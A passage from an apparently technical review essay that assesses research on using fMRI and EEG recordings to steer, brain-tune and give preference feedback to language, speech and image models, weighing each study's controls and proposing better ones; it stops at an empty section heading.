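This is better evidence than the 100% result, because the steering vector can now introduce errors as well as correct them. The effect was sensitive to steering strength, though, with accuracy typically rising at moderate strengths and falling at higher ones. The range of strengths the researchers searched for Llama 3 8B was a fifth of the range for most of the other models.

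The averaged direction may also improve accuracy without improving reasoning. Suppose a model says "true" too rarely. Most of its mistakes will be on true conclusions, so most successful changes, and therefore their average, will push it toward "true". On 100 true and 100 false conclusions, the model might get 60 and 95 right at first, then 80 and 85 right when the averaged direction makes it say "true" more often. Accuracy would rise from 77.5% to 82.5%, although the model would be no better at telling true conclusions from false ones.

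This can happen with directions for logical correctness. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) built a steering vector from the difference between the mean activations that led to right and wrong judgements about syllogisms. In the two models that a fixed multiplier had failed to improve, negative multipliers generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive ones raised it on invalid arguments, so the vector partly controlled how readily the model called an argument valid.

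Random directions can't control for this, because nobody selected them for having corrected mistakes. A better control would be to run the search with random signals, keep the changes that produced right answers, and average those. Both averages would then benefit from the answer key in the same way, so any remaining advantage of the scan-based average would have to come from the recordings.

### Adding scans to ordinary training

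The second method changes the model's weights. In its first version, training moves the model's activations for problems it got wrong toward the corrected activations from the search, while keeping them in place for problems it already solved. Xiao and colleagues compared six models before and after training and found that accuracy on new problems rose significantly in seven of eight categories. Because the search used the right answers to decide which changes to keep, a fairer comparison is with a model trained directly on those answers.

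The second version makes that comparison. Ordinary training on labels penalises the model for giving a low probability to the right answer. The combined method adds a reward for similarity between the mapped activations and the scans:

loss = label loss − λ × average similarity

The multiplier λ was 0.1 for most models. The similarity term applies only to problems that the model originally got wrong, and only to participants who got them right. This term doesn't need the search, so it avoids the repeated checking that produced the 100% result.

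Across 10 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the brain objective raised test accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points over training on labels alone, with gains ranging from 0.5 to 6.4 points. Scores on four general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed roughly the same.

The gain is small enough that set-up choices matter. Xiao and colleagues used a different similarity measure for two models because it worked slightly better, and one of those two had already been through the first version of brain training. For three other models, they left out three participants whose scans had corrected fewer than 60% of wrong answers. Training on labels alone had no equivalent options to adjust. The significance tests compare five training runs per model, so they account for chance variation between runs but don't test whether scans from ten other people would work equally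 well.

The 13-point figure comes from one model, Mistral-7B, on a kind of problem absent from its training, such as inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P. The best of five runs scored 83.7% with the brain objective and 70.5% with labels alone. Comparing best runs can exaggerate a difference. If both methods averaged 68%, but the standard deviation across runs was 8 points for one and 2 for the other, their best runs would differ by about 7 points on average. The large gap is interesting, but a typical run shouldn't be expected to improve by that much.

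Training made the activations more similar to the scans on the measure used in training, which leaves out the intercept. But the ordinary brain score, the correlation across problems, rose for some models and fell for others. The gains therefore can't be explained by the models becoming generally more like brains, and a researcher can't choose the most useful model by brain score alone.

### What the controls exclude

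The controls are stronger than in most work on this subject. They make several simple explanations less plausible.

| Comparison by Xiao and colleagues | Result | Explanation that it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Random signals instead of scans | Fewer corrected answers within small bounds, and smaller gains from training | The model's own activations account for the whole effect |
| Random directions in activation space | Fewer corrected answers | Any push of the right size would work |
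| Scans from language regions, or from regions active in many demanding tasks | Fewer corrected answers than with deduction regions | Activity from any part of the brain would work equally well |
| Right answers encoded as training targets instead of scans | No improvement over random signals | Knowing which conclusions are true is enough to produce the training gain |

Random signals are the most important control, because directions made from them lie in the same small part of the activation space as directions made from scans. For a map fitted to 36 problems, that part has at most 35 dimensions, so outperforming random signals is a meaningful result. However, training with random signals also improved on training with labels alone, so only the difference between that gain and the gain from the brain objective can be attributed to the recordings.

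Xiao and colleagues repeated both methods with scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain data. They used scans of 20 people comparing pairs of pictures that differed in shape or texture, and gave five models written descriptions of the pictures. The search corrected about 80% of wrong answers, more than either random control, and the brain objective again did better than labels alone. Because the people saw pictures while the models read text, shared wording can't explain the result.

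In this second experiment, as in the first, the questions had two possible answers and participants pressed a button to give theirs. For training, the researchers chose the 10 people whose scans had worked best in the search, and applied the brain objective only to questions that the search had been able to correct. The experiment supports the claim that the method works on another task, but because the people and questions were selected this way, it doesn't show how much most people's scans would help.

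### What text could supply instead

A scan of someone solving a problem correctly also records that person choosing the correct button. Xiao and colleagues selected voxels that were more active between the conclusion and the button press than during the premises. Their deduction regions include part of the precentral gyrus, which contains the motor cortex. The scans may therefore give a model information about which answer the person chose. A control that uses random signals can't rule this out, because random signals don't contain that information.

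The control with encoded answers addresses this possibility only for training, where the model already receives the right answers as labels, so a second copy can add little. At inference time, when the search changes the activations of a model with fixed weights, the researchers didn't compare the scans with encoded answers or with an ordinary difference of means computed from labels.

Problem structure could also explain the results. The dataset sorts problems by whether the conclusion is true, whether it contains a negation, and whether the solution needs two premises or three. People's brains probably respond differently to these categories, so the model could learn from the scans which problems belong together. The software that estimated the brain responses used the same categories when choosing how to reduce noise, which may have made those categories more prominent in the scans. A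 short written description of each problem could also convey this structure, which a true-or-false label can't.

Text can supply rich targets for steering. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) paired syllogisms about real things with abstract versions, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y". They recorded a model's activations on the abstract versions, trained small networks to predict those activations from the model's activations on the original versions, and steered the model toward the predictions. Their score multiplies accuracy by a penalty for relying on whether a conclusion sounds plausible. Across six models, the average score in English rose from 58.1 to 97.0.

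Simpler methods can also produce large gains. Valentino and colleagues used a difference of means to raise the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on syllogisms from 58.2% to 73.6%. The larger Llama 3.2 3B did not improve with a fixed multiplier, but its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6% when they chose the multiplier's sign based on whether the argument's activation resembled the activations of valid or invalid arguments.

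These gains can't be compared directly with those from brain data. The text methods used thousands of examples and problems about real things, where models often err by accepting conclusions because they are plausible. Made-up words mostly prevent this error, so abstract versions of the fMRI problems might help much less. But computers can generate unlimited logic problems with known answers. When Xiao and colleagues added up to 192 such problems to the training of Mistral-7B, the brain objective still gave better results than labels alone. This is evidence that the scans add something to plain labels, though the experiment used only one model and did not test richer descriptions of the problems.

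Researchers could test the structural explanation without new scans by swapping recordings between similar problems. For example, if a problem has a true syllogistic conclusion that contains no negation and needs three premises, they would replace its scan with the same person's scan from another problem in that category. If the swapped scans worked as well as the originals, the useful information would be the category and the answer, both of which text can supply. If the originals worked better, they would contain something more specific about how the person solved that problem.

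The code and data are public, but no independent replication or detailed critique appears to have been published by early October 2026. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review that did not retest the result, describes the work as steering that raised accuracy by up to 13 points across ten models. However, the search for steering directions used six models, and the 13-point gain came from a separate experiment that trained one model with the brain objective.

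### From correct answers to intended behaviour

Xiao and colleagues tested whether scans can help models give correct answers. Every participant was trying to do the same thing, so the study, like the MEG and EEG experiments, couldn't test whether a recording helps a model tell different goals apart. Better reasoning may help a model carry out an intention it has understood correctly, but it could equally help the model pursue the wrong one.

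The method would also need major changes to work with intentions. The correct answer determines which of the model's responses need changing, which people's scans are used, and when the search stops. When people want different things from the same request, no single answer is correct for all of them. Researchers would need an independent way to find out what each person wanted before they could judge whether steering had moved the model closer to it.

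## Training models toward and away from brain activity

Xiao and colleagues added scans to ordinary training as a small extra reward, whereas in brain-tuning the recordings are often the main training target. Mineault and colleagues hoped that this kind of training would teach models how people reach their judgements, but the results so far are narrower. Training on recordings can raise a model's brain score and improve its performance on some language tasks, but the one attempt that used moral judgements did neither.

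### How recordings enter the loss

To brain-tune a model, a researcher adds a small output layer, called a head, that predicts brain activity from the model's activations. In a common version, the head averages the activations h₁ to h_N over a few seconds of speech and multiplies the average by a table of weights, W:

ŷ = W · mean(h₁, …, h_N)

brain loss = mean of (ŷ − y)²

Here y is the recorded response, with one number per voxel, and ŷ is the prediction. This is an encoding model, except that training adjusts the language model as well as the head.

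Suppose an activation is the single number 2, and the head multiplies it by 1.5 to predict a response of 3, but the recorded response is 5. Fitting an ordinary encoding model would keep the activation at 2 and raise the multiplier to 2.5. Brain-tuning changes both. One small training step might raise the multiplier to 1.9 and the activation to 2.3, for a prediction of 4.37. After training, the researcher discards the head and keeps the changed model.

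A falling loss is weak evidence that the model has improved, because the head may be doing all the work, or memorising noise. The usual check is to fit a new encoding model to the tuned model's activations and see whether the brain score has risen on stories left out of training. There is also a risk that the model forgets what it could do before. One remedy is to keep training it on its original task at the same time:

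total loss = a × task loss + b × brain loss

The multipliers a and b determine how much performance on the task the model may give up for a better fit to the recordings.

### An attempt with moral judgements

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to human values. It tested whether a model trained on both fMRI scans and ETHICS, a benchmark of written moral questions, would answer ETHICS better than a model trained on ETHICS alone. The scans, published by Jorie Koster-Hale and colleagues in 2013, were of people who read short scenarios and rated how moral each action was on a four-point scale. The experiment used the part of ETHICS that asks whether an action goes against common sense morality.

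The four models belong to the BERT family, which classifies text instead of writing it, and have between 108 and 864 million parameters. Each model had one head to answer ETHICS questions and another to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions. Each scenario spanned several brain images, so Karpov and colleagues tried several ways of choosing among them. Using an image from near the end tended to give the best accuracy.

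| Model | Average accuracy, ETHICS only | Average accuracy, ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% (7 runs) | 57.0% (35 runs) |
| BERT-large | 59.2% (16 runs) | 62.0% (28 runs) |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% (18 runs) | 80.6% (4 runs) |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% (3 runs) | 52.9% (9 runs) |

The scans helped two models slightly and hurt the other two, but results varied widely between runs. DeBERTa's three runs without fMRI averaged 64.1%. The best reached 92.3%, so the other two must have averaged 50%, the same as guessing. When training fails this often, nobody could detect a benefit of two or three points from the scans, and the unequal numbers of runs make the comparison even harder.

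Brain scores didn't rise significantly either. DeBERTa's score was 0.271 before any training, 0.273 after training on ETHICS and fMRI together, and 0.237 after training on fMRI first and ETHICS second. RoBERTa's fell from 0.173 to between 0.144 and 0.156. The models scored no better in regions linked to moral reasoning than in visual regions, which served as a control because no improvement was expected there.

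None of the models came to fit brain activity better, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a better fit would improve moral judgement. Karpov and colleagues call their attempts unsuccessful and ask for more recordings of moral reasoning. The result seems inconclusive, because the failure could be due to the amount of data, the unstable training or the idea itself.

A positive result would have needed another control: a model trained on the participants' own moral ratings, without any scans. Only an improvement over that model would be evidence that the recordings helped. High accuracy on ETHICS also wouldn't show that a model is aligned, because a model can classify actions as most people do and still take the ones it classifies as wrong.

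Nobody appears to have published a larger version of this experiment by early October 2026. The nearest successor, *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva, 2025), concerns social understanding. It used brain scans of people watching the sitcom *Friends* to tune a model that takes in sound and video, targeting the superior temporal sulcus, a region important for processing social information. Recordings of people following a plot are much easier to collect in large numbers than recordings of moral decisions, but they don't show which part of the social situation the model has learned about.

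### Brain-tuning on stories

Models that process speech have given better results. Earlier work had found that they predict activity in the brain's language regions mainly because they track the sounds of speech. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) wanted these models to represent more of the meaning of speech. They used fMRI recordings of eight people, who each listened to 27 stories (6.4 hours) from The Moth Radio Hour, a storytelling podcast. For each listener, they tuned separate copies of Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, each with about 90 million parameters.

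Brain scores in the language regions rose by a relative 30% for Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which would take a score of 0.20 to 0.26. Whisper's score did not rise significantly, and no model improved in the primary auditory regions, which mostly process sound. The researchers also removed simple sound features from the activations and measured what share of the score disappeared. If a score of 0.20 drops to 0.08, for example, those features accounted for 60% of it. This share fell for all three models in the language regions.

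The tuned models also did better than the originals on five of six tasks, including recognising speech and identifying words. The exception was recognising emotions, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. For Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, 6.4 hours of stories is less than 0.7% of the audio they originally learned from, so any consistent gain is interesting. To find the source of the gains, Moussa and colleagues replaced the brain recordings with other training targets.

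| Training target | Result |
|---|---|
| Recordings scrambled in blocks | Lower brain score than the original model, and no gain on the tasks |
| Activations of a larger speech model | Lower brain score; as good as the original or better on the tasks, but generally worse than brain-tuning |
| The audio of the stories, without recordings | About the same as the original on the tasks |
| Activations of the text models GPT-2 and Llama 2 | Gains on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most |

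The first and third rows make it unlikely that the gain came just from more training or from hearing the stories. The last row casts some doubt on whether the recordings supplied something unique, since a text model's activations improved the same two tasks.

Those two tasks, identifying the speech sounds in a clip and predicting the phonetic type of a sentence, are also odd tests of meaning. Moussa and colleagues reason that text models are rich in meaning, so a task they help with must benefit from meaning. But text models also learn about spelling, which is closely related to sound. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026), an essay for neuroscientists by one of the co-authors, describes a similar problem. Text models can predict activity in the auditory cortex, even though they have never processed speech, because words with more letters usually have more sounds.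 When Toneva's group disrupted the information about word length in a text model, it could no longer predict this activity. The same relationship between letters and sounds could explain some of the benefit of text models on the sound task.

The first study tuned one model per person, which limits the training data to what that person can provide. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) pooled brain recordings from three listeners who had each heard 16.1 hours of stories, then tested the tuned models on the five other listeners and on 16 people from a different dataset. Brain scores rose by up to 50%. For new listeners, an encoding model needed only about a fifth of the usual data to match the original model's best score, which would help anyone who can scan each person for only an hour or two.

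Pooling keeps the model from predicting differences between listeners, because all three share one output head and so get the same prediction. If their responses to a clip are 1, 2 and 6, the squared error is smallest when the model predicts 3, their average. Moussa and Toneva presented the listeners one at a time, which worked better in their tests than training on the averaged response, but the best shared prediction is the same. The method therefore moves a model toward what listeners have in common. This is useful for learning about language, but much less useful for representing one person's attitudes, the first benefit that Thiergart and Dalrymple hoped for.

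The pooled model improved on the tasks as the researchers added recordings, and eventually matched a speech model tuned on Llama 2's activations for the same stories. Collecting those activations requires no brain scanner. However, tuning on them did not produce the same growth in brain scores. The recordings evidently contain information about brain responses that Llama 2's activations lack, but that information gave the model no advantage on these tasks.

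Further evidence suggests that brain-tuned models learn about the brain and not just the scanner. According to *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), language models tuned on fMRI also become better at predicting electrocorticography (ECoG), which measures voltages with electrodes on the surface of the brain. fMRI measures blood oxygenation, which has different sources of noise, so an improvement that carries over to ECoG probably reflects the brain's response to language.

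*Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025) tuned text models on the brain activity of bilingual people reading stories in English and Chinese. The tuned models had higher brain scores than the originals and did better on most language tasks across several languages. The tests included languages in which the participants were not fluent. Gains in those languages can't come from the participants' knowledge of them, so the tuning must have changed something that the models use for many languages. Comparing the tuned models with the originals doesn't show whether that change required brain activity or only more training on the stories.

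### Training a model to predict the brain badly

If fitting brain activity makes a model better at language, damaging that fit should make it worse. Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, with BERT, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. They used brain recordings from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading 11 stories from The Moth Radio Hour.

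The method uses gradient reversal. The head learns to predict the recordings as usual, but training pushes the model's activations in the opposite direction, to make those predictions worse. In the earlier example, the head's multiplier still rises from 1.5 to 1.9, but the activation falls from 2 to 1.7 instead of rising to 2.3. The prediction is then 3.23, compared with 3.8 if only the head had changed. The real brain loss uses the squared correlation between predictions and recordings, which counts a strongly negative correlation as a good fit too. The model therefore has to remove the information itself, because reversing the sign of the predictions wouldn't make the fit worse. A second loss keeps the model good at predicting words.

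For comparison, Merlin and Toneva gave other copies of the models the same text and the same kind of reversed training, but with the brain images in random order. These copies had no real relationship between the text and the images to unlearn. The researchers kept a participant's pair of models only if the brain score had dropped significantly and the two models did not differ significantly at predicting words. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* recordings, six of the eight participants met both conditions.

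They then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 datasets, using simple classifiers that predict the answer from the models' activations. The datasets cover grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. A typical question is whether a verb agrees with its subject.

| Model and recordings | Overall result for the models trained away from the brain | Abilities that fell significantly |
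|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | Worse (p < 0.001) | All five |
| BERT, radio stories | Worse (p < 0.01) | Syntax, semantics |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | Worse, narrowly missing significance (p = 0.055) | None |
| GPT-2, radio stories | Inconsistent | None |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | Worse (p < 0.001) | Syntax, semantics |
| Llama, radio stories | Worse (p < 0.001) | Syntax, morphology |

In the inconsistent case, the training had also lowered the brain score less. The average drop across all six combinations was significant, but the drop was not significant for any single ability.

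The main results are win rates, so it is hard to tell how much performance the models lost. A model wins on a dataset if it scores significantly higher than the other over six repetitions with different random starting points. A model that scores between 80.0% and 80.2% every time beats one that scores between 79.5% and 79.7%, and this counts the same as a win by 20 points. The win rates show that the damage was fairly consistent, and the abstract calls it substantial, but small losses on many datasets would produce the same win rates.

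The matching supports a causal claim. Within each pair, the planned difference was whether the recordings corresponded to the text, so that correspondence must have contributed to the drop. But the training removed whatever in the activations predicted the recordings, and Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length, position and static word embeddings account for most of GPT2-XL's fit in one set of recordings. A model that loses information about such features will do worse on tests of grammar and word meaning, even if resemblance to a brain has no value of its own.

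Scrambling the images also changes how strongly the training affects the model. With real recordings, the head can find a pattern, and the reversed training consistently changes the model to counter it. With images in random order, there is no stable pattern, so the changes largely cancel out. Training away from the brain may therefore have disrupted the models more in every way than the scrambled controls. Both groups predicted words equally well, which is some reassurance, but the researchers tested this on a small amount of text from the same chapter or stories, and a difference too small to reach significance can still be real.

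A fairer test would replace the recordings with another target that is equally easy to predict from the text, such as word frequency and part of speech, or another language model's activations. The case that brain recordings are special would be much stronger if unlearning them did more damage than unlearning the other target for the same loss of fit, but would fail if the damage were equal.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models toward the recordings. These brain-tuned models beat the comparison models in all six combinations, but only the comparison models had gone through reversed training, which makes the effect of brain-tuning harder to isolate. The brain-tuned models also did significantly better overall than the original models in four of the six combinations, but they had received extra training in predicting the words of the stories. The study did not include a control that used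 ordinary brain-tuning with scrambled images.

### New information or a replaceable training signal

One explanation for these gains is that brain recordings contain information, missing from text, about how people understand language. Another is that they act as a regulariser, an addition to training that stops a model from fitting its data too closely. For example, the penalty on large weights in ridge regression improves predictions even though it contains no knowledge of the subject. If recordings work this way, predicting a second, complicated signal keeps the model's activations general, and a signal that is cheaper to collect could have the same effect.

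The speech results do not fit the simplest form of the regulariser explanation. If any complicated target helped, scrambled recordings should have helped too, and they didn't. Xiao and colleagues found that random signals worked better than labels alone, which suggests a regularising effect, but real scans worked better still. The content of the recordings seems to matter, at least for some models.

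Useful content in brain recordings may also be available from other sources. A speech model trained only on sound captures little about meaning. A brain recording of someone who understands a story can supply some of what is missing, but so can a text model given the transcript.

This explanation is harder to apply to text models, because they have already learned a great deal about meaning from far more text than anyone could read in a scanner. If recordings still improve them, the extra information would have to be something that readers add, such as which details they notice or which distinctions matter to them. The gains over the original models could come from that information, but they could also come from extra training on the stories.

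An experiment could separate the explanations by tuning three copies of a text model on the same stories. The first copy would learn to predict brain recordings, the second a stronger text model's activations, and the third both. If the third copy did better than the second, and scrambled recordings did not produce the same improvement, the recordings would contain something useful that the stronger model lacks. The experiment would need a lot of brain data. Toneva notes that tuning a large model takes more than any one study usually provides.

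Even then, the useful information might have nothing to do with what a person wants. The story experiments recorded people who were listening, reading or watching, and none of the studies here measured whether a model follows anyone's intentions. Most of the models could not have been tested for this, because wav2vec 2.0 processes sound, BERT fills in missing words, and the versions of GPT-2 and Llama that Merlin and Toneva used continue a text without having been specially trained to follow instructions. Toneva's goal for brain-tuning is to give neuroscientists better models of the brain, and brain scores and language tasks are sensible measures of that. To use it for alignment, researchers would have to start with a model that already follows instructions and check whether brain-tuning makes it better at working out what people mean by ambiguous instructions.

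## EEG as a source of human feedback

EEG can record a person's reaction to an AI system's output, such as a robot's movement, a sentence or a generated picture. A decoder can then score that reaction, and the score can replace a rating. Robotics researchers have tried this for almost a decade, and since 2025 others have tried it with text and images. In the brain-tuning experiments, by contrast, none of the people were reacting to an AI system's output.

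### The brain's response to a mistake

When people notice a mistake, the voltage on their scalp changes in a characteristic way called an error-related potential. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a negative peak about 80 milliseconds after a person makes an error, then a larger positive one between 200 and 500 milliseconds. Mistakes by others, including robots, also evoke error-related potentials. The response is involuntary, so a robot could in principle learn from a person who only watches.

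In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) used error-related potentials as a reward for a robot that was learning which action each human gesture called for. With seven people and a simulated robot, their decoder detected these potentials with a balanced accuracy of 91%, which was enough for the robot to learn. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of mistakes and the share of correct actions that the decoder recognises. Plain accuracy can mislead because mistakes are usually the minority. If a robot errs in 20% of trials, a decoder that never detects a mistake is still 80% accurate.

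Achanccaray and colleagues found only 13 studies that used these signals in collaboration between people and robots. All were done in laboratories, and their average detection accuracies ranged from 54% to 87.2%. High mental workload and boredom both weakened the response.

In a more recent experiment, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. The reward at each step was

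r = r_task + α(0.5 − p)

where r_task rewards success and penalises collisions, p is the decoder's probability that an observer saw a mistake, and α sets the weight of the EEG. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without EEG, 37% with α at 0.3, and only 14% with α at 0.5. Results varied widely around these averages.

However, the recordings came from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier study, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm. Old recordings can provide feedback on the arm's actions only if a program already knows which actions are mistakes and pairs them with recordings of mistakes. Kim and colleagues do not explain how they paired them. In a master's thesis on a similar task, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) also replayed old EEG. The robot learned about as well as it did with a carefully designed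 reward, even though some decoders were barely better than chance. A comparison with random feedback would show whether the content of the EEG was responsible.

### Errors and disagreement in text

Feedback on a chatbot's answer has to distinguish approval from disapproval, which may be harder than detecting a mistake. Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, tested this with 13 students chosen for their similar views on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights. The students watched short news clips and then read comments one word at a time. The last word determined which side the comment took, as in "women in Iran deserve more independence". After each comment, the students pressed a button to show whether they agreed.

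From the EEG, a decoder could distinguish morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy and false factual statements from true ones with 66%, but it could not distinguish agreement from disagreement. A language model can usually recognise a morally charged comment from the text, so it doesn't need an EEG for that. The feedback a chatbot would need is whether the students agreed, and that came from their button presses.

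Natural conversation adds a timing problem. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder for each of two people as they watched a cursor jump toward or away from a target. The decoders were right 67% of the time for one person and 64% for the other. When the same people talked with an AI agent that completed sentences in more and less expected ways, the decoders' output fluctuated throughout, with no clear response to the important words.

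Two people are too few to show that the method fails, but the difficulty is general. A cursor jumps at a known moment, whereas a listener might object to an answer at any word or only after thinking about it. The experiment also treated unexpected words as signs of low agreement, such as "mold" in "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold." People can dislike a predictable answer or welcome a surprising one, so a decoder that detects surprise would be a poor guide to whether they like an answer.

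### Training a language model on readers' EEG

Harada and Oseki trained a language model on preferences inferred from EEG, which they believe nobody had done before. They used a part of the ZuCo corpus in which 12 people read 400 sentences from film reviews. Existing labels classify 140 of the sentences as positive, 137 as neutral and 123 as negative. Harada and Oseki paired positive sentences with neutral and negative ones and treated the positive sentence in each pair as the preferred one.

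Their decoder is a version of Llama-3-8B that gives each sentence a score. For every word, it receives the usual text embedding together with 840 numbers from the EEG recorded while the reader looked at that word. Training minimises

loss = log(1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

where s₁ is the score of the preferred sentence and s₂ the score of the other. If the scores are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31. If the decoder gets them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31. Harada and Oseki trained the decoder on nine tenths of the sentences, tested it on pairs from the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every tenth, for a total of 3,640 pairs.

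| Decoder's input | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

The 3.6 percentage point gain from EEG with the first model amounts to about 131 pairs. Each positive sentence appears in about 26 test pairs, so better scores for a few sentences could account for the gain. The noise control makes it unlikely that just any extra input would have helped, but it is a weak comparison because noise gives the decoder hundreds of useless numbers per word to fit. The EEG could also have helped by reflecting word length or eye movements, which the experiment with EEG-weighted attention did not rule out either.

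Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, to write positive film reviews. Their method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. It minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

Here y₁ is the preferred text and y₂ the other one, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the original model. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training reacts to differences. The loss falls as y₁ becomes more likely relative to y₂ than it was under the original model. The EEG recordings affect training only by helping to decide which text in each pair is y₁.

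To compare EEG with human feedback, Harada and Oseki used the 47 sentences that annotators had also rated on a five-point scale. Pairing 22 positive sentences with 23 others gave 506 pairs. They trained one copy of GPT-2-large on preferences from the annotators' ratings, another on the choices of the decoder with EEG, and a third on the choices of the text-only decoder. GPT-4o judged which copy wrote more positive reviews. The copy trained with EEG beat the untrained model and did about as well as the other two, or slightly better.

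Harada and Oseki conclude that feedback from EEG can perform comparably to explicit human feedback. But feedback from the text-only decoder, which used no brain recordings, also performed comparably. If that decoder's accuracy on the full set carries over, it chose correctly in about 401 of the 506 pairs, compared with 419 for the decoder with EEG. Training sets that similar should produce similar models. The copy trained on human ratings did no better than either, which suggests that the test is too insensitive to detect differences in label quality.

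More fundamentally, the experiment didn't measure anyone's preferences. The readers saw one sentence at a time and tried to work out its sentiment. They never compared two sentences or reported which they liked, and someone who enjoys a scathing review still had to recognise it as negative. "Preferred" therefore meant "more positive". Text models can judge this well enough that Harada and Oseki used GPT-4o for the final evaluation, and the same model could have labelled the training pairs.

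One of the trained model's outputs also shows why positivity is a poor substitute for preference. Given the start of a review that questioned whether anyone needed a 77-minute film on its subject, the model answered "Absolutely!" and praised the film. This counts as a success in the experiment, but it would annoy a critic who wanted help finishing a negative review.

The method also needs more labels than its description suggests. In each round of testing, the decoder had learned from sentiment labels for 90% of the sentences, so the EEG saved labelling only the remaining 10%. The method would save meaningful work if a decoder trained once could label a much larger set of recordings, but no such set exists yet.

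### Revising images until the viewer seems satisfied

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded people's actual opinions of an AI system's output. Ten healthy volunteers each saw 130 generated images with their prompts and pressed a button to say whether each image satisfied them. Some prompts were difficult, such as a request for a picture with exactly seven ice cubes and three coins. The volunteers rated each image twice in a row, and the researchers discarded images with inconsistent ratings. They call the resulting collection the Brain–LLM Interface Dataset.

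The decoder used two seconds of EEG, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press. The best version started from LaBraM, a model other researchers had trained on a large amount of EEG, and predicted the button press with 80.7% accuracy. A simpler classifier reached 77.9%. The researchers had balanced the two answers, so guessing would give 50%.

The evidence mostly suggests that the decoder detected people's opinions rather than their preparation to press a button. Accuracy was highest between one and two seconds before the press and fell as the press approached. Of all the regions tested, leaving out the electrodes over the areas that control movement reduced accuracy least, and leaving out the frontal electrodes reduced it most, to 75.9%.

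The decoder may still have learned to detect features of the pictures instead of the viewers' opinions of them. If images with garbled lettering usually disappointed people, a brain response to the lettering would predict dissatisfaction. Researchers could test this by predicting the ratings from the image and prompt alone, then measuring how much adding the EEG improves the predictions.

Zhang and colleagues report no test on new people, and they acknowledge that accuracy is limited without calibrating to each person. They also describe no test restricted to images that nobody in the training data had seen. The 80.7% is therefore best read as the accuracy for someone who has already rated about a hundred images with a button while wearing the EEG cap.

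They then built the decoder into a loop. An image model produces a picture, and the decoder estimates the probability that the viewer is satisfied. If the probability is at least 0.5, the loop stops. Otherwise, a second model criticises the picture and rewrites the prompt for another attempt, up to five revisions. Five people judged the final images, so the success rates do not depend on the decoder's estimates.

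| Image model | Satisfactory first images | Satisfactory images after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.8% | 92.4% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58.1% | 95.2% |

The loop improved results for all seven image models that Zhang and colleagues tried, including three not listed here. The gains look smaller on a five-point rating scale, where Doubao's average rose only from 4.13 to 4.23.

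The only baseline was the first image, so the comparison combines the effect of the EEG with the effect of getting up to five more attempts. The EEG determines when to stop but not what changes, because the model that rewrites the prompt receives only the original prompt, the current prompt and the picture. Scores rose steadily with each revision, which could result from rewriting alone if rewriting tends to improve a picture, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that the EEG guides the process.

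A rough calculation suggests that both effects matter. Suppose that each revision is no better than a fresh attempt, and that the decoder is right 80% of the time about good and bad images alike. If 65% of attempts are satisfactory, as with GPT-4o Image, the loop would end with a satisfactory picture about 88% of the time, only because the decoder is more likely to accept good pictures. This is not far below the 92.4% that Zhang and colleagues observed. For Stable Diffusion XL, the same calculation gives only about 10%, far below the observed 27.6%, so the rewritten prompts probably account for most of the improvement with that model.

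To separate the two, researchers could stop the loop at random while keeping the average number of revisions the same. They could also use an automatic measure to decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues already used one to evaluate the pictures, with a vision model checking whether each picture matched the prompt. If stopping this way produced equally good pictures, the EEG would be unnecessary for prompts like these, where success mostly depends on getting the number of coins or the spelling right.

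### How often an 80% decoder misdirects the loop

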